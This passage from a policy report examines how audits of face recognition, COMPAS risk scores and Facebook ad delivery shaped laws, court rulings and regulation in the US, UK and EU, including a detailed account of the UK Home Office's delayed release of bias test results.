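The ban fits that fear of monitoring better than it fits the audits. High error rates for one group are a reason to require testing or set a minimum standard. The coalition supporting the ban, quoted in the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, objected to the government's power to track people and to discriminatory policing. Brian Hofer, who chaired neighbouring Oakland's privacy commission, told Mehrotra the biggest worry for the future was that the technology would "get too good". The think tank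 ITIF opposed the ban and asked for safeguards on use, which is closer to what the error rates alone would justify.

The supervisors would probably have passed the ban without the audits. The vote was eight to one, with two members absent, and the dissenter, Catherine Stefani, objected on public safety grounds. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, the board did not debate the ban itself that day and instead discussed burdens on the police and the transit system. The ban took little from the police, whose trial of face recognition had run from 2013 to 2017, according to My TechDecisions. It is harder to say whether Peskin would have put the ban in the January draft if nobody had tested the software. Face recognition was one item on the ACLU's list of technologies in 2014, but by 2019 it stood out. The audits are a plausible reason, along with the news from China and the calls for regulation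 that civil-rights groups and Microsoft made, according to the World Economic Forum (2019).

In Kingdon's terms, the audits fed the problem stream by giving supporters a reason to single out one technology. The ACLU's model ordinance had supplied the policy stream since 2014, and the politics stream consisted of Proposition B and an already sympathetic board. The ACLU contributed to both the proposed cause and the effect, because it ran one of the audits, wrote the model ordinance and helped to draft the law. Collier points out in the addendum that rival explanations need not exclude one another, and here the audit was one of the campaign's tools.

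The ban counts as a binding rule, level 4 on the outcome scale. Later in 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors amended it to allow devices with built-in face recognition if a department needs the device for essential work and cannot get it without the feature. The wider oversight system has been slow. The San Francisco Office of the City Administrator's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) found that 31 technologies in use when the law passed still had no approved plan for their use.

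### Washington State's testing clause

In March 2020, Washington State enacted the law that most closely matches what audits such as *Gender Shades* tested. It lets public agencies use face recognition if, among other conditions, the vendor opens its product to independent tests of accuracy and of "unfair performance differences" between groups, defined by characteristics such as race, skin tone, gender and age. If a test finds a material difference, the vendor has 90 days to put a plan in place to reduce it.

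The audit influenced the clause through Microsoft, a company it had named. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called in December 2018 for laws requiring vendors to allow third-party testing for bias. The sponsor of the Washington bill, State Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft, and the company supported the bill. Microsoft had already closed most of its own accuracy gap, so it had a commercial reason to favour a rule that would expose slower rivals. The ACLU's Washington branch opposed the bill because it wanted a moratorium.

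The evidence that the audits shaped this clause is much stronger than any evidence from San Francisco. But the law's supporters also wanted to keep the technology on sale, and a group that publishes error rates in the hope of a ban may instead help write the rules for using the technology.

### June 2020 and the bills in Congress

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020. IBM announced its concessions on face recognition on 8 June, Amazon on 10 June and Microsoft on 11 June. Amazon later extended its one-year pause on police use indefinitely.

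The audits again pass the timing test, since they came more than two years before the companies' concessions, but that delay is a reason to doubt that they were enough. Amazon had answered every earlier criticism by defending the product. The politics changed in the two weeks after George Floyd's death. His death had nothing to do with face recognition, though, and the companies could have offered many other concessions. They probably gave up this product because the audits had already tied it to racial error. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress that vendors and users shared a duty to test AI for bias and to have the tests audited.

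The findings had little effect in Congress, although prominent senators sponsored bills to restrict facial recognition. In February 2020, Senators Cory Booker and Jeff Merkley proposed a moratorium on federal use until Congress set rules. In June, Senator Edward Markey and others introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology and withheld some grants from states and cities that did not do the same. Its sponsors cited NIST's test results. They reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but it never reached a vote in either chamber. The answer to the citation question is clearly yes for these bills, but the outcome stayed at level 3.

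### Reversals in Virginia and New Orleans

In 2021 Virginia's legislature effectively banned local police from using face recognition by requiring a specific state law to authorise it. It passed such a law the next year. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020, then allowed it again in July 2022 for investigating violent crime. No new measurement explains either reversal. Violent crime had risen, and pressure on politicians had shifted from protests about policing to complaints about safety.

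Virginia's second law relies on audit results more directly than its first. It lets police use only algorithms that have scored at least 98 per cent true positives in a NIST evaluation and have shown minimal variation across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. The 98 per cent threshold limits only false negatives, whereas NIST had found the largest demographic gaps in false positives. Only the requirement of minimal variation covers those, and the legislature gave no number for "minimal".

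### The European Union's AI Act

Legislators used both arguments in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act bans the police from using live face recognition to identify people in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. It treats most other remote biometric identification as high-risk and sets requirements for data quality, accuracy and human checking. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, legislators justified the ban by citing the feeling of constant surveillance and by writing that technical inaccuracies can lead to biased results, particularly with regard to age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability.

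The recitals of the EU AI Act cite no study. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, already had a nearly identical sentence on inaccuracy, so the finding was part of the case from the beginning. The audits fit the duties on high-risk systems better than they fit the ban, which, as in San Francisco, fits the surveillance argument best.

### Counting the American states

Published counts of American states that limit police face recognition vary with how much a rule must do to qualify. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted fifteen at the end of 2024, up from twelve in 2022. The narrower counts in the rows below come from the same list.

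| What counts as a limit | States |
|---|---|
| Any limit on police use, including one made by a court | 15 |
| Limits made by legislation (leaves out New Jersey, where an appeal court ruled that defendants must be told) | 14 |
| Legislation that reaches beyond body cameras (also leaves out New Hampshire and Oregon) | 12 |
| A rule that a match cannot be the sole basis for an arrest | 7 |
| A warrant, court order or probable cause | 4 |
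| Testing and accuracy standards | 2 |

The figure of 12 falls to 11 if Minnesota's law covers only body cameras, and Laperruque's map and chart are inconsistent on that point. California is no longer counted because its 2019 ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired in January 2023. The legislature had written into the ban that the technology misidentified women, young people and people of colour.

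The last row is the most informative about audits. Only Colorado and Virginia have adopted the remedy that follows most directly from an error-rate study. Washington is missing from that row, perhaps because its law requires vendors to permit testing but sets no standard they must meet. The more common rules limit when police may search and what they may do with a match. These rules would make sense even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, so a legislator can support them without having read an audit.

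### Two wider samples

Face recognition is an unusually favourable case, with several audits, a government test and a well-organised campaign. For a broader check, Schiff coded 274 mentions of focusing events in 63 US federal AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020. Nearly 96 per cent were events the study calls traditional, a category that covers geopolitics and military affairs, technical advances, adoption by industry and government, expert concerns, and milestones such as a computer winning at Go. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, while only ten mentioned a scandal, a disaster or a protest.

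Schiff's second count is more relevant here because audits normally produce indicators. Of 294 mentions of indicators, 84 per cent were traditional. Of the 63 documents, 57 discussed AI in ethical terms, but only 13 contained an indicator about harm, fairness or scandal. Officials were using the language of ethics but citing little of the evidence. Schiff suggests that they may have lacked workable solutions, or found the larger reforms unacceptable.

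One reason for caution is that a single person did all the coding, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. Schiff also used "focusing event" far more loosely than Birkland does. Most of the documents came from the executive branch, whose agencies write strategies and research plans. Those documents would not show that an audit had changed the mind of a senator or a city council, and Schiff accepts that this may have happened. The study is good evidence that audits had little place in federal AI strategy before 2021, but weak evidence about legislation.

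Birhane and colleagues instead started with the audits and looked for their consequences. They found the clearest effects in journalism. Work by ProPublica and The Markup, two American investigative outlets, preceded a settlement in which the Justice Department required Facebook to stop using an ad-targeting tool for housing. It also preceded the end of a liver-allocation algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients. Campaign groups also had marked effects, often by suing. The effects of academic audits were usually unclear at publication and emerged over years, if at all. The academic studies that produced the most visible changes had publicly named a target and then drawn the attention of the press, activists or regulators.

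Part of the difference may come from the sampling. Birhane and colleagues compared a large set of academic papers, most of them obscure, with a few prominent organisations outside universities, and any sample of the best-known newsrooms will contain more successes. They also defined impact broadly enough to include press coverage, and relied on news stories and the auditors' own reports. This approach is reasonable for a survey, but it does not test whether the audits caused the impacts.

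In one of their examples, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its products and later announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces. Before the announcement, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had also filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. The audit and the complaint both pass the timing test, so timing alone can't show which of them, if either, led to the change.

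## Publishing the finding: timing, messenger and control

The researchers who audited commercial face software chose their own publication dates. In Britain, by contrast, the Home Office decided when to release test results for the face-matching software that police forces share. The ministry, which is responsible for policing, had bought the software and commissioned the test. Police chiefs learned the main finding in September 2024, more than a year before it was made public on 4 December 2025.

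### Fourteen months

Police across the United Kingdom can search for an unknown person's face in the Police National Database. An officer submits a still from a security camera or a phone, and software from the German company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, forces make around 25,000 of these searches a month. A trained operator compares the returned photographs by eye, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms.

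In winter 2023 the department commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software, while also working to increase the number of searches. It already had some reason to expect a problem, because its own tests in 2022 had found more false positives for women than for men. Wilding and Boffey reported those results in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, for the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a newsroom attached to the campaign group Liberty.

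Their article also covers what happened next. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from the laboratory's review that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong people when the photograph showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold so that the software would return only closer matches. The council noted that this greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 per cent to 14 per cent, and forces complained that they were losing leads. The council reversed the change the following month.

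In July 2025 the home secretary, Yvette Cooper, announced that the government would write a specific legal framework for police face recognition, according to Computer Weekly. The laboratory's final report is dated October. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, heard of the bias only in the last week of November. On 4 December the Home Office published the results and opened a public consultation on the new law.

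The regulator complained the next day. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The ICO can fine organisations and order them to change how they handle personal data. The people using the software had known of the fault for fourteen months before the regulator did. A second overseer, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, could not have pressed the matter for most of that time because the biometrics half of the job was vacant for just under a year, until November 2025.

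The Home Office said that it had acted on the findings by buying a replacement algorithm and asking the police inspectorate to investigate, and that the police had reissued their training and guidance. It did not mention that police chiefs had raised the threshold and lowered it again. The public learned this a week later from Wilding and Boffey, who had seen the council's documents.

### False alerts per thousand searches

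The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) explains how the testers measured the errors. They photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting and extras agencies, and searched for them in a set of about 180,000 custody photographs balanced by sex and by three broad ethnic groups. The set included the volunteer's own photograph in 3,513 searches. It was missing in another 3,914, so any face the software returned in those searches was a false alert.

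The table converts the laboratory's percentages into false alerts per 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database.

| Match threshold | Correct match returned, if the person is in the database (%) | False alerts, white people | False alerts, Asian people | False alerts, Black people | False alerts, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
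| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 |

The published headline false-alert rates come from the 0.80 row: 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people, 5.5 per cent for Black people and 9.9 per cent for Black women. As in *Gender Shades*, the figure for a whole ethnic group hides a difference between women and men. The rate for Black men at that setting was only 0.4 per cent.

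Wilding and Boffey reported that Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as white women at certain settings. The ratio is correct but imprecise, because the rate for white women probably rests on a single false match. About 800 of the searches would have been for white women, and their rate of 0.1 per cent would amount to less than one false match. The rate for Black women is much more certain, with a margin of error of roughly 50 to 150 false alerts per 1,000, and even the lower end is far above the rate for white people.

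Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would tell the journalists which threshold officers were using. But the department's own summary gives a correct match in "over 99%" of searches at the operational setting, and in the laboratory's results the software reached 99 per cent only at 0.80 or below. If officers were searching at 0.80 or lower, the gaps in the bottom three rows are the relevant ones.

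The number of people affected also depends on whom the police search for. Suppose that 1,000 searches had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as recent arrests in England and Wales, and that none of the people sought were in the database. At 0.80 the software would produce five or six false alerts. Nearly four would come from the 72 searches for Asian men and one from the 10 searches for Black women, while the 692 searches for white men would produce almost none. Each false alert returns the custody photograph of someone else, usually from the same group, who may become a suspect. Police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody has published how many people they questioned by mistake.

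The published figures make it hard to tell whether police chiefs were right to lower the threshold again. On the laboratory's photographs, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 would lose about seven correct matches in every 100, far too few to explain a fall from 56 per cent to 14 per cent. Stills from security cameras are worse photographs and tend to score lower, so the stricter setting may have removed many genuine matches, but it may equally have removed many false ones. To find out, the council would have needed to count how many leads officers confirmed before and after the change, and no such count has appeared.

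A higher threshold also shifts some of the inequality from false alerts to missed matches. At 0.90 there were no false alerts, but the software found 97.9 per cent of the Asian volunteers in the set, 91.3 per cent of the white volunteers and 86.9 per cent of the Black volunteers.

### The consultation that opened the same day

Publishing the test cannot have caused the consultation, which opened the same day. Officials must have written the consultation paper and its 17 questions beforehand, and Cooper had announced the framework in July. In the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the policing minister, Sarah Jones, described a year of preparatory talks with police, regulators and campaign groups. The paper already proposed a new oversight body, listed court injunctions among the body's possible powers and asked what rules it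 should set against bias.

The finding, unlike its publication, came early enough to have influenced the proposal. The Home Office had commissioned the test, and police chiefs knew the result ten months before Cooper's announcement. But there is little sign that the result drove the proposal. The Home Office's *Options assessment* begins its case for legislation with the *Bridges* judgment, in which the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. In the consultation paper, the department argued mainly that police needed clearer law to use the technology "at significantly greater scale". It mentioned the laboratory's test as an example of good practice and gave no error rates.

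A later publication could still have influenced what the government finally proposed. The table compares the consultation paper with the plans the Home Office announced on 4 November 2026 in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*.

| Subject | Consultation, December 2025 | Government plans, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | One new body, with powers to be decided | An independent watchdog |
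| Injunctions | One option in a list of powers | Available in extreme cases against forces that do not comply |
| Bias testing | Already required for face-recognition algorithms that the Home Office funds; further rules possible | Independent testing for age, sex and race bias in any technology that law enforcement uses |
| Code of practice | Possible, with Parliament's approval | A legal code for police and a separate one for businesses |

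The bias-testing row shows the clearest change, and it fits what the laboratory found. The duty now covers technologies that the Home Office does not fund, and the government has moved from asking about testing rules to promising one. Publication may have helped, since everyone who answered the consultation could read the results first. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reported 1,261 online responses and 588 by email. But the change is a small step from existing policy, and the department had already asked the public about testing rules, so it might have adopted them anyway.

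The official account of the evidence does not support the claim that the laboratory's test influenced the government. In the government's formal response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), ministers said that they had considered talks with interested groups, a public dialogue and a survey of 3,920 adults, but they did not list the test. About four in five people surveyed called searches of this kind always or usually acceptable. The survey was published on the same day as the test, so everyone who took part had answered without knowing the test results. Releasing the results earlier might have changed those answers, though nobody can say by how much.

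A promise of independent testing leaves many questions unanswered. The Home Office has described its replacement algorithm, made by the French company Idemia, as having no statistically significant bias, but an algorithm can meet that standard because the test was too small to detect a real gap. With the old software at a threshold of 0.85, Black women had 12 false alerts per 1,000 searches and white women had none, yet the laboratory judged the variation at that setting too small to be statistically significant. Idemia's algorithm did much better, with no false alerts for any group over a wide range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. However, those results come from the same collection of mostly good photographs, so they are weaker evidence of how the algorithm performs on blurred stills.

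The replacement has also been slow to arrive. In December 2025 the Home Office expected operational tests early in 2026. By November 2026 it promised that forces could start adopting the new algorithm in 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned about the old one.

The law does not yet exist. The King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's legislative programme, placed the framework in a Police Reform Bill. On 17 November, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, was still awaiting the bill's arrival in Parliament. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked which safeguards would go into the Act and which into the code, how officials would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. On 25 November, Parliament's Home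 Affairs Committee opened a wider inquiry into police technology. Its *New inquiry* (2026) notes concerns about bias in face recognition and invites evidence until 3 February.

The case therefore reaches level 3 on the outcome scale, a formal proposal. The proposal was under way before the test became public, so other causes account for most of that score.

### Who delivers the finding, and in what form

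The public received two accounts of the same laboratory figures. The Home Office wrote that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups. Wilding and Boffey wrote that police had lobbied to keep a biased system. The evidence supports both accounts, but only the journalists' account gave readers a decision to object to and identified who had made it. In Deborah Stone's terms, the department presented the problem as having an inadvertent cause, a technical fault, while the journalists presented something closer to an intentional cause.

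Case histories like this cannot separate the effect of the wording from other influences, but an experiment can, at least for a small outcome. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports a field experiment on more than 7,300 US state legislative offices by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff, who also coded the federal AI documents discussed earlier. Late in 2021, working with a well-known AI think tank, they sent each office one of six emails at random and invited it to a webinar for legislators.

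Each email told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, gave only the think tank's background and a link to its website. Each kind came in two versions, one framing AI around technological competition and the other around ethics. One story was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from Detroit whom face-recognition software had misidentified. The researchers counted clicks on the links, registrations for the webinar and attendance. They had registered their plan in advance, which stopped them from choosing a flattering measure afterwards.

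The stories raised engagement by 34 per cent over the control emails, and the expert information raised it by 28 per cent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical framing did as well as the economic one in both parties. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, as did offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

These are relative increases. If 100 of every 1,000 control offices had clicked, 128 would have clicked after the expert emails and 134 after the stories. Clicking a link takes an aide a few seconds, and the experiment did not track whether any office later introduced or supported a bill. In Kingdon's terms, it tested a way to get noticed at the start of softening up, at a time when most state legislatures had done little on AI. Legislators who already receive a lot of mail about AI may respond differently.

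The experiment also did not test whether the messenger matters, because every email came from the same think tank. An auditor cannot infer from it whether a government laboratory persuades more than a newspaper or a campaign group. But personal stories and statistics worked about equally well, so an auditor who has both the Williams case and an error table can send both.

### Public release, private notice or a confidential briefing

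Immediate public release makes a finding available to every venue at once, so no single recipient can bury it. It also leaves people exposed to the fault until the developer repairs it, and if attackers can exploit the fault, they learn where to look. The auditor loses the chance to hear about a mistake in the test before critics do. Public attention may also fade before anyone has drafted a rule.

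Giving the company private notice with a fixed deadline, as *Actionable Auditing* did, deals with several of these risks. The company gets time to make repairs, and the auditor keeps control of the publication date. But the company can also prepare its answer, and may announce a fix on the day of publication, so that officials hear of the problem and its solution together. The Home Office had the same advantage without needing notice, because it published the fault alongside a successful test of the replacement.

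The deadline keeps private notice from turning into a confidential briefing. A briefing does have the advantage of reaching the people who run the system, who acted quickly on one in September 2024. An auditor who accepts confidentiality may also get material that no outsider could obtain, such as the 180,000 custody photographs in the laboratory's test. Some findings, including detailed instructions for defeating a safeguard, should probably stay confidential permanently.

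But the British case shows what can happen when only the users of a system hear that it is faulty. The forces that lost leads could complain to the police chiefs, but the people whose custody photographs the software was wrongly returning didn't know about the fault, and neither did the regulator. This is the kind of closed circle that Baumgartner and Jones described. A similar difficulty arises when AI developers redact outside reviews of their own safety.

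Contract terms could have prevented much of the risk. A commissioning agreement can set a publication date before anyone knows the results, and can require the tester to inform the regulator and the operator on the same day. Responding to the Home Office's release of the results, Webster asked for something similar, saying that oversight needs "the timely publication of relevant research". Officials could still delay a release, for example if criminals could exploit a flaw it describes, but they would have to give the reason to somebody outside the police.

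The agreement should also cover the operating threshold, since the same software can look fair at 0.90 and badly biased at 0.70. Some British tests already come closer to this. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, a National Physical Laboratory test of another police product, lists the three thresholds and two watchlist sizes at which the laboratory judged fairness. If a police force states which threshold and watchlist size it uses, readers can look up the error rates that apply.

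## Choosing where to take the finding: regulators, courts or legislatures

Regulators, courts and legislatures can all use a published finding, but they have different powers. A regulator or court can act if the conduct breaks an existing law. A legislature can forbid something that is still legal, but its members have to make time for the subject and agree on a text. Audits published by American reporters and researchers between 2016 and 2019 found large racial disparities in software that scored criminal defendants, delivered housing advertisements and selected patients for extra care, and the findings ended up in different venues.

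### What counts as a fair risk score

On 23 May 2016 ProPublica published its audit of COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014, kept only the pretrial cases, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. It counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated 5 or above, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending.

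The table gives the results for the Black and white defendants with two years of records.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 (51.4%) | 966 (39.4%) |
| Scored medium or high | 2,174 | 854 |
| Reoffended, out of those scored medium or high | 1,369 (63.0%) | 505 (59.1%) |
| Scored medium or high, out of those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
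| Scored low, out of those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |

ProPublica based its headline on the last two rows of the table. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score, and white reoffenders were much more likely than black reoffenders to have a low one. Northpointe replied by citing the row above them. About 60 per cent of defendants with a medium or high score reoffended in both groups, so a judge could read the score the same way whoever the defendant was. ProPublica answered that the results look very different to defendants, especially those the software had wrongly marked as future criminals.

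Both sides' arithmetic was correct. In the invented example below, software scores two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, it flags 60 per cent of the people who later reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Flags that prove right | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
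| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

Group A has more reoffenders, so the software flags more of its members and makes more mistakes. Those mistakes also fall on a smaller pool of people who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general relation. If p is the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), V is the share of flags that prove right and T is the share of reoffenders flagged, then:

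false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × T

If two groups have different base rates and the predictions are imperfect, V (the share of flagged people who reoffend), T (the share of reoffenders who are flagged) and the false-positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups. In Broward County, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false-positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because COMPAS flagged 72 per cent of Black reoffenders but only 52 per cent of white reoffenders.

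The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the records overstate the difference between the groups. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data. The two-year reoffending rate for the whole sample should have been 36.2 per cent, not 45.1. The correction changes the share of flagged defendants who reoffend but has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so it leaves ProPublica's main finding intact.

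No law stated which of these rates had to be equal, but a court soon responded to ProPublica's finding. A Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his COMPAS score, and Loomis's due-process challenge was already before the state's supreme court when ProPublica published. Seven weeks later, in *State v. Loomis*, the court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to go on using the software. The justices quoted the finding, noted that Northpointe disputed it, and ordered written warnings to accompany COMPAS scores in the reports that judges read before sentencing. One warning is that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

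### New York City studies the question

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill on the algorithms that city agencies use. Vacca said ProPublica's investigation had inspired it, according to ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms*. His statement is stronger evidence of the investigation's influence than a citation, although the account comes from ProPublica itself. Vacca was also motivated by his inability to answer constituents' questions about decisions made with such systems, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019), a history of the process written with a coalition of civil-rights groups and researchers.

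The bill shrank in stages. At first it required agencies to publish the source code of any algorithm they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing, and to let the public test it. At a hearing in October, city officials objected that this would be hard to carry out, endanger the city's computer security and help people game the systems. A later draft asked the mayor only to publish a list of the systems and their purposes, with a plan for releasing technical information. On 7 December an amended version dropped disclosure altogether and created a task force to make recommendations. Council members had little reason to oppose a bill that asked only for a study, and they passed it 47 to 0 four days later.

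The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force first met in the summer of 2018 and spent months debating what an automated decision system was. In April 2019 its chairs told the council that the group still had no agreed definition and had not examined any system the city used, and that the city did not plan to give it a list. Members from outside government had repeatedly asked for specific examples. In its final report, the task force (2019) explained that the wording of the law that created it could cover a spreadsheet with a sum in it. Some members wanted the city's new oversight body to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the group recommended only what everyone could accept. The law had already made the group's recommendations advisory and allowed agencies to withhold proprietary information.

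The report appeared in November 2019, three and a half years after ProPublica's article and nearly two years after Vacca had left office. Mayor Bill de Blasio created a post for an official to manage algorithms, and the next administration cut it in 2022, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025).

A task force can end a matter in this way because officials can point to it when asked what they are doing about the problem. The problem then leaves the agenda, and by the time the recommendations arrive, the sponsor may have left and the press may have moved on. This was more likely with New York's task force because it could not demand information, included officials from the agencies it was studying, and worked by consensus. The risk would be lower with a body that can compel disclosure and must deliver a draft rule.

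Work on the subject continued, but slowly. A week after the task force reported, a council member introduced a bill requiring agencies to report their algorithms every year, and the council later passed such a law. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation (2026) published the fourth annual report in March 2026, listing a record number of tools.

In November 2025 the New York City Council passed three bills that together create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. In *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025), the council called it the first municipal office of its kind. The office is supposed to assess agencies' tools before and after they go into use, and to investigate complaints of discrimination. A month before the vote, Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, had objected that the bills did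 not set criteria for an audit.

The city had until June 2026 to open the office, and its budget includes $1.4 million for six staff. In July, City & State found no sign that the office existed (*Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*, 2026). In August the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, told City & State that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools because it relies on agencies to report their own (*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). The council had dropped the requirement for such a list nearly nine years earlier.

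The 2018 law scores 2 on the outcome scale because it only created an inquiry. The annual reporting law scores 4 because it is a binding rule, but it requires agencies to disclose their tools, not to equalise error rates. Neither law could affect COMPAS in Florida.

### Idaho and California legislate on risk scores

Two states went further than New York City. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican member of Idaho's House of Representatives, and Cherie Buckner-Webb, a Democratic state senator, sponsored a bill on pretrial risk scores. KTVB, a Boise television station, cited ProPublica's investigation when it reported on the bill, but that doesn't show what prompted the sponsors to act. Chaney, who wrote the bill, credits suggestions from a professor, Wexler, in his Law360 article *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*. He explains that the original text would have required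 developers to prove their tools free of bias before any court used them.

The final law left out that requirement. Opponents asked whether a strict rule on bias would delay the use of risk scores to reduce jail crowding, according to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*. Chaney answered that if the tools could not meet the rule, perhaps the state should do without them. The phrase "free of bias" also had no settled meaning. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool that passes Northpointe's test will usually fail ProPublica's, so a court applying the clause would have had to choose between the two tests.

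Legislators passed a transparency law instead. According to *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), developers must publish the documents and data they used to build or validate a tool, and cannot refuse by claiming trade secrecy. Defendants can inspect the calculations behind their own scores. EPIC called it the first state law of its kind. The law took effect on 1 July 2019, and LegiScan's *ID H0118* (2019) records no votes against it in either chamber.

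California's legislature declared in SB 36 that the state should measure bias in pretrial tools by gender, income, race or ethnicity, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. Each agency that uses a pretrial tool had to validate it by July 2021, must validate it again at least every three years, and must publish the results, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. The law sets no limit on how large a gap between groups may be.

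Both laws score 4. They make it easier for a defence lawyer or researcher to repeat ProPublica's audit, but a tool with the same error rates as those in the Broward County table could still comply with either law.

### Housing advertisements and a law from 1968

In October 2016 ProPublica reporters Julia Angwin and Terry Parris bought a housing advertisement on Facebook and used the company's menus to hide it from people with African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "affinities". Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. A single test was enough because the Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing advertisements that express a preference based on race. A year later ProPublica bought more rental advertisements, excluding groups such as mothers and Jews, and Facebook approved those too.

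Law enforcers acted under existing statutes. Washington State's attorney general opened an investigation, and in July 2018 Facebook signed a binding agreement to remove such exclusions nationwide. The federal housing department (HUD) filed its own complaint that August and brought a formal charge on 28 March 2019. HUD also alleged that even when an advertiser asked for a broad audience, Facebook's delivery system showed the advertisement mainly to the kinds of people it predicted would respond.

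The best public evidence for that allegation appeared the following week in *Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019). The researchers bought advertisements with identical targeting and varied only the content. Facebook reports an audience's sex but not its race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build audiences whose white and Black members lived in different regions. The regions where Facebook reported that people saw each advertisement then indicated the viewers' race.

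Facebook advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. Those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85 per cent female, and those for taxi jobs one that was 75 per cent Black. Delivery was also skewed when the researchers made the pictures almost transparent, so that people could barely see them but software could still read them. This suggests that Facebook's automated reading of the images, rather than viewers' reactions, caused much of the skew.

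HUD's charge came before these experiments, so they did not trigger it, but they may have influenced the remedy. Facebook chose to have the case heard in federal court, and the Justice Department settled it in June 2022, when the company was called Meta. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed, and agreed to stop using a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers for housing advertisements. It also had to build a system to reduce skewed delivery.

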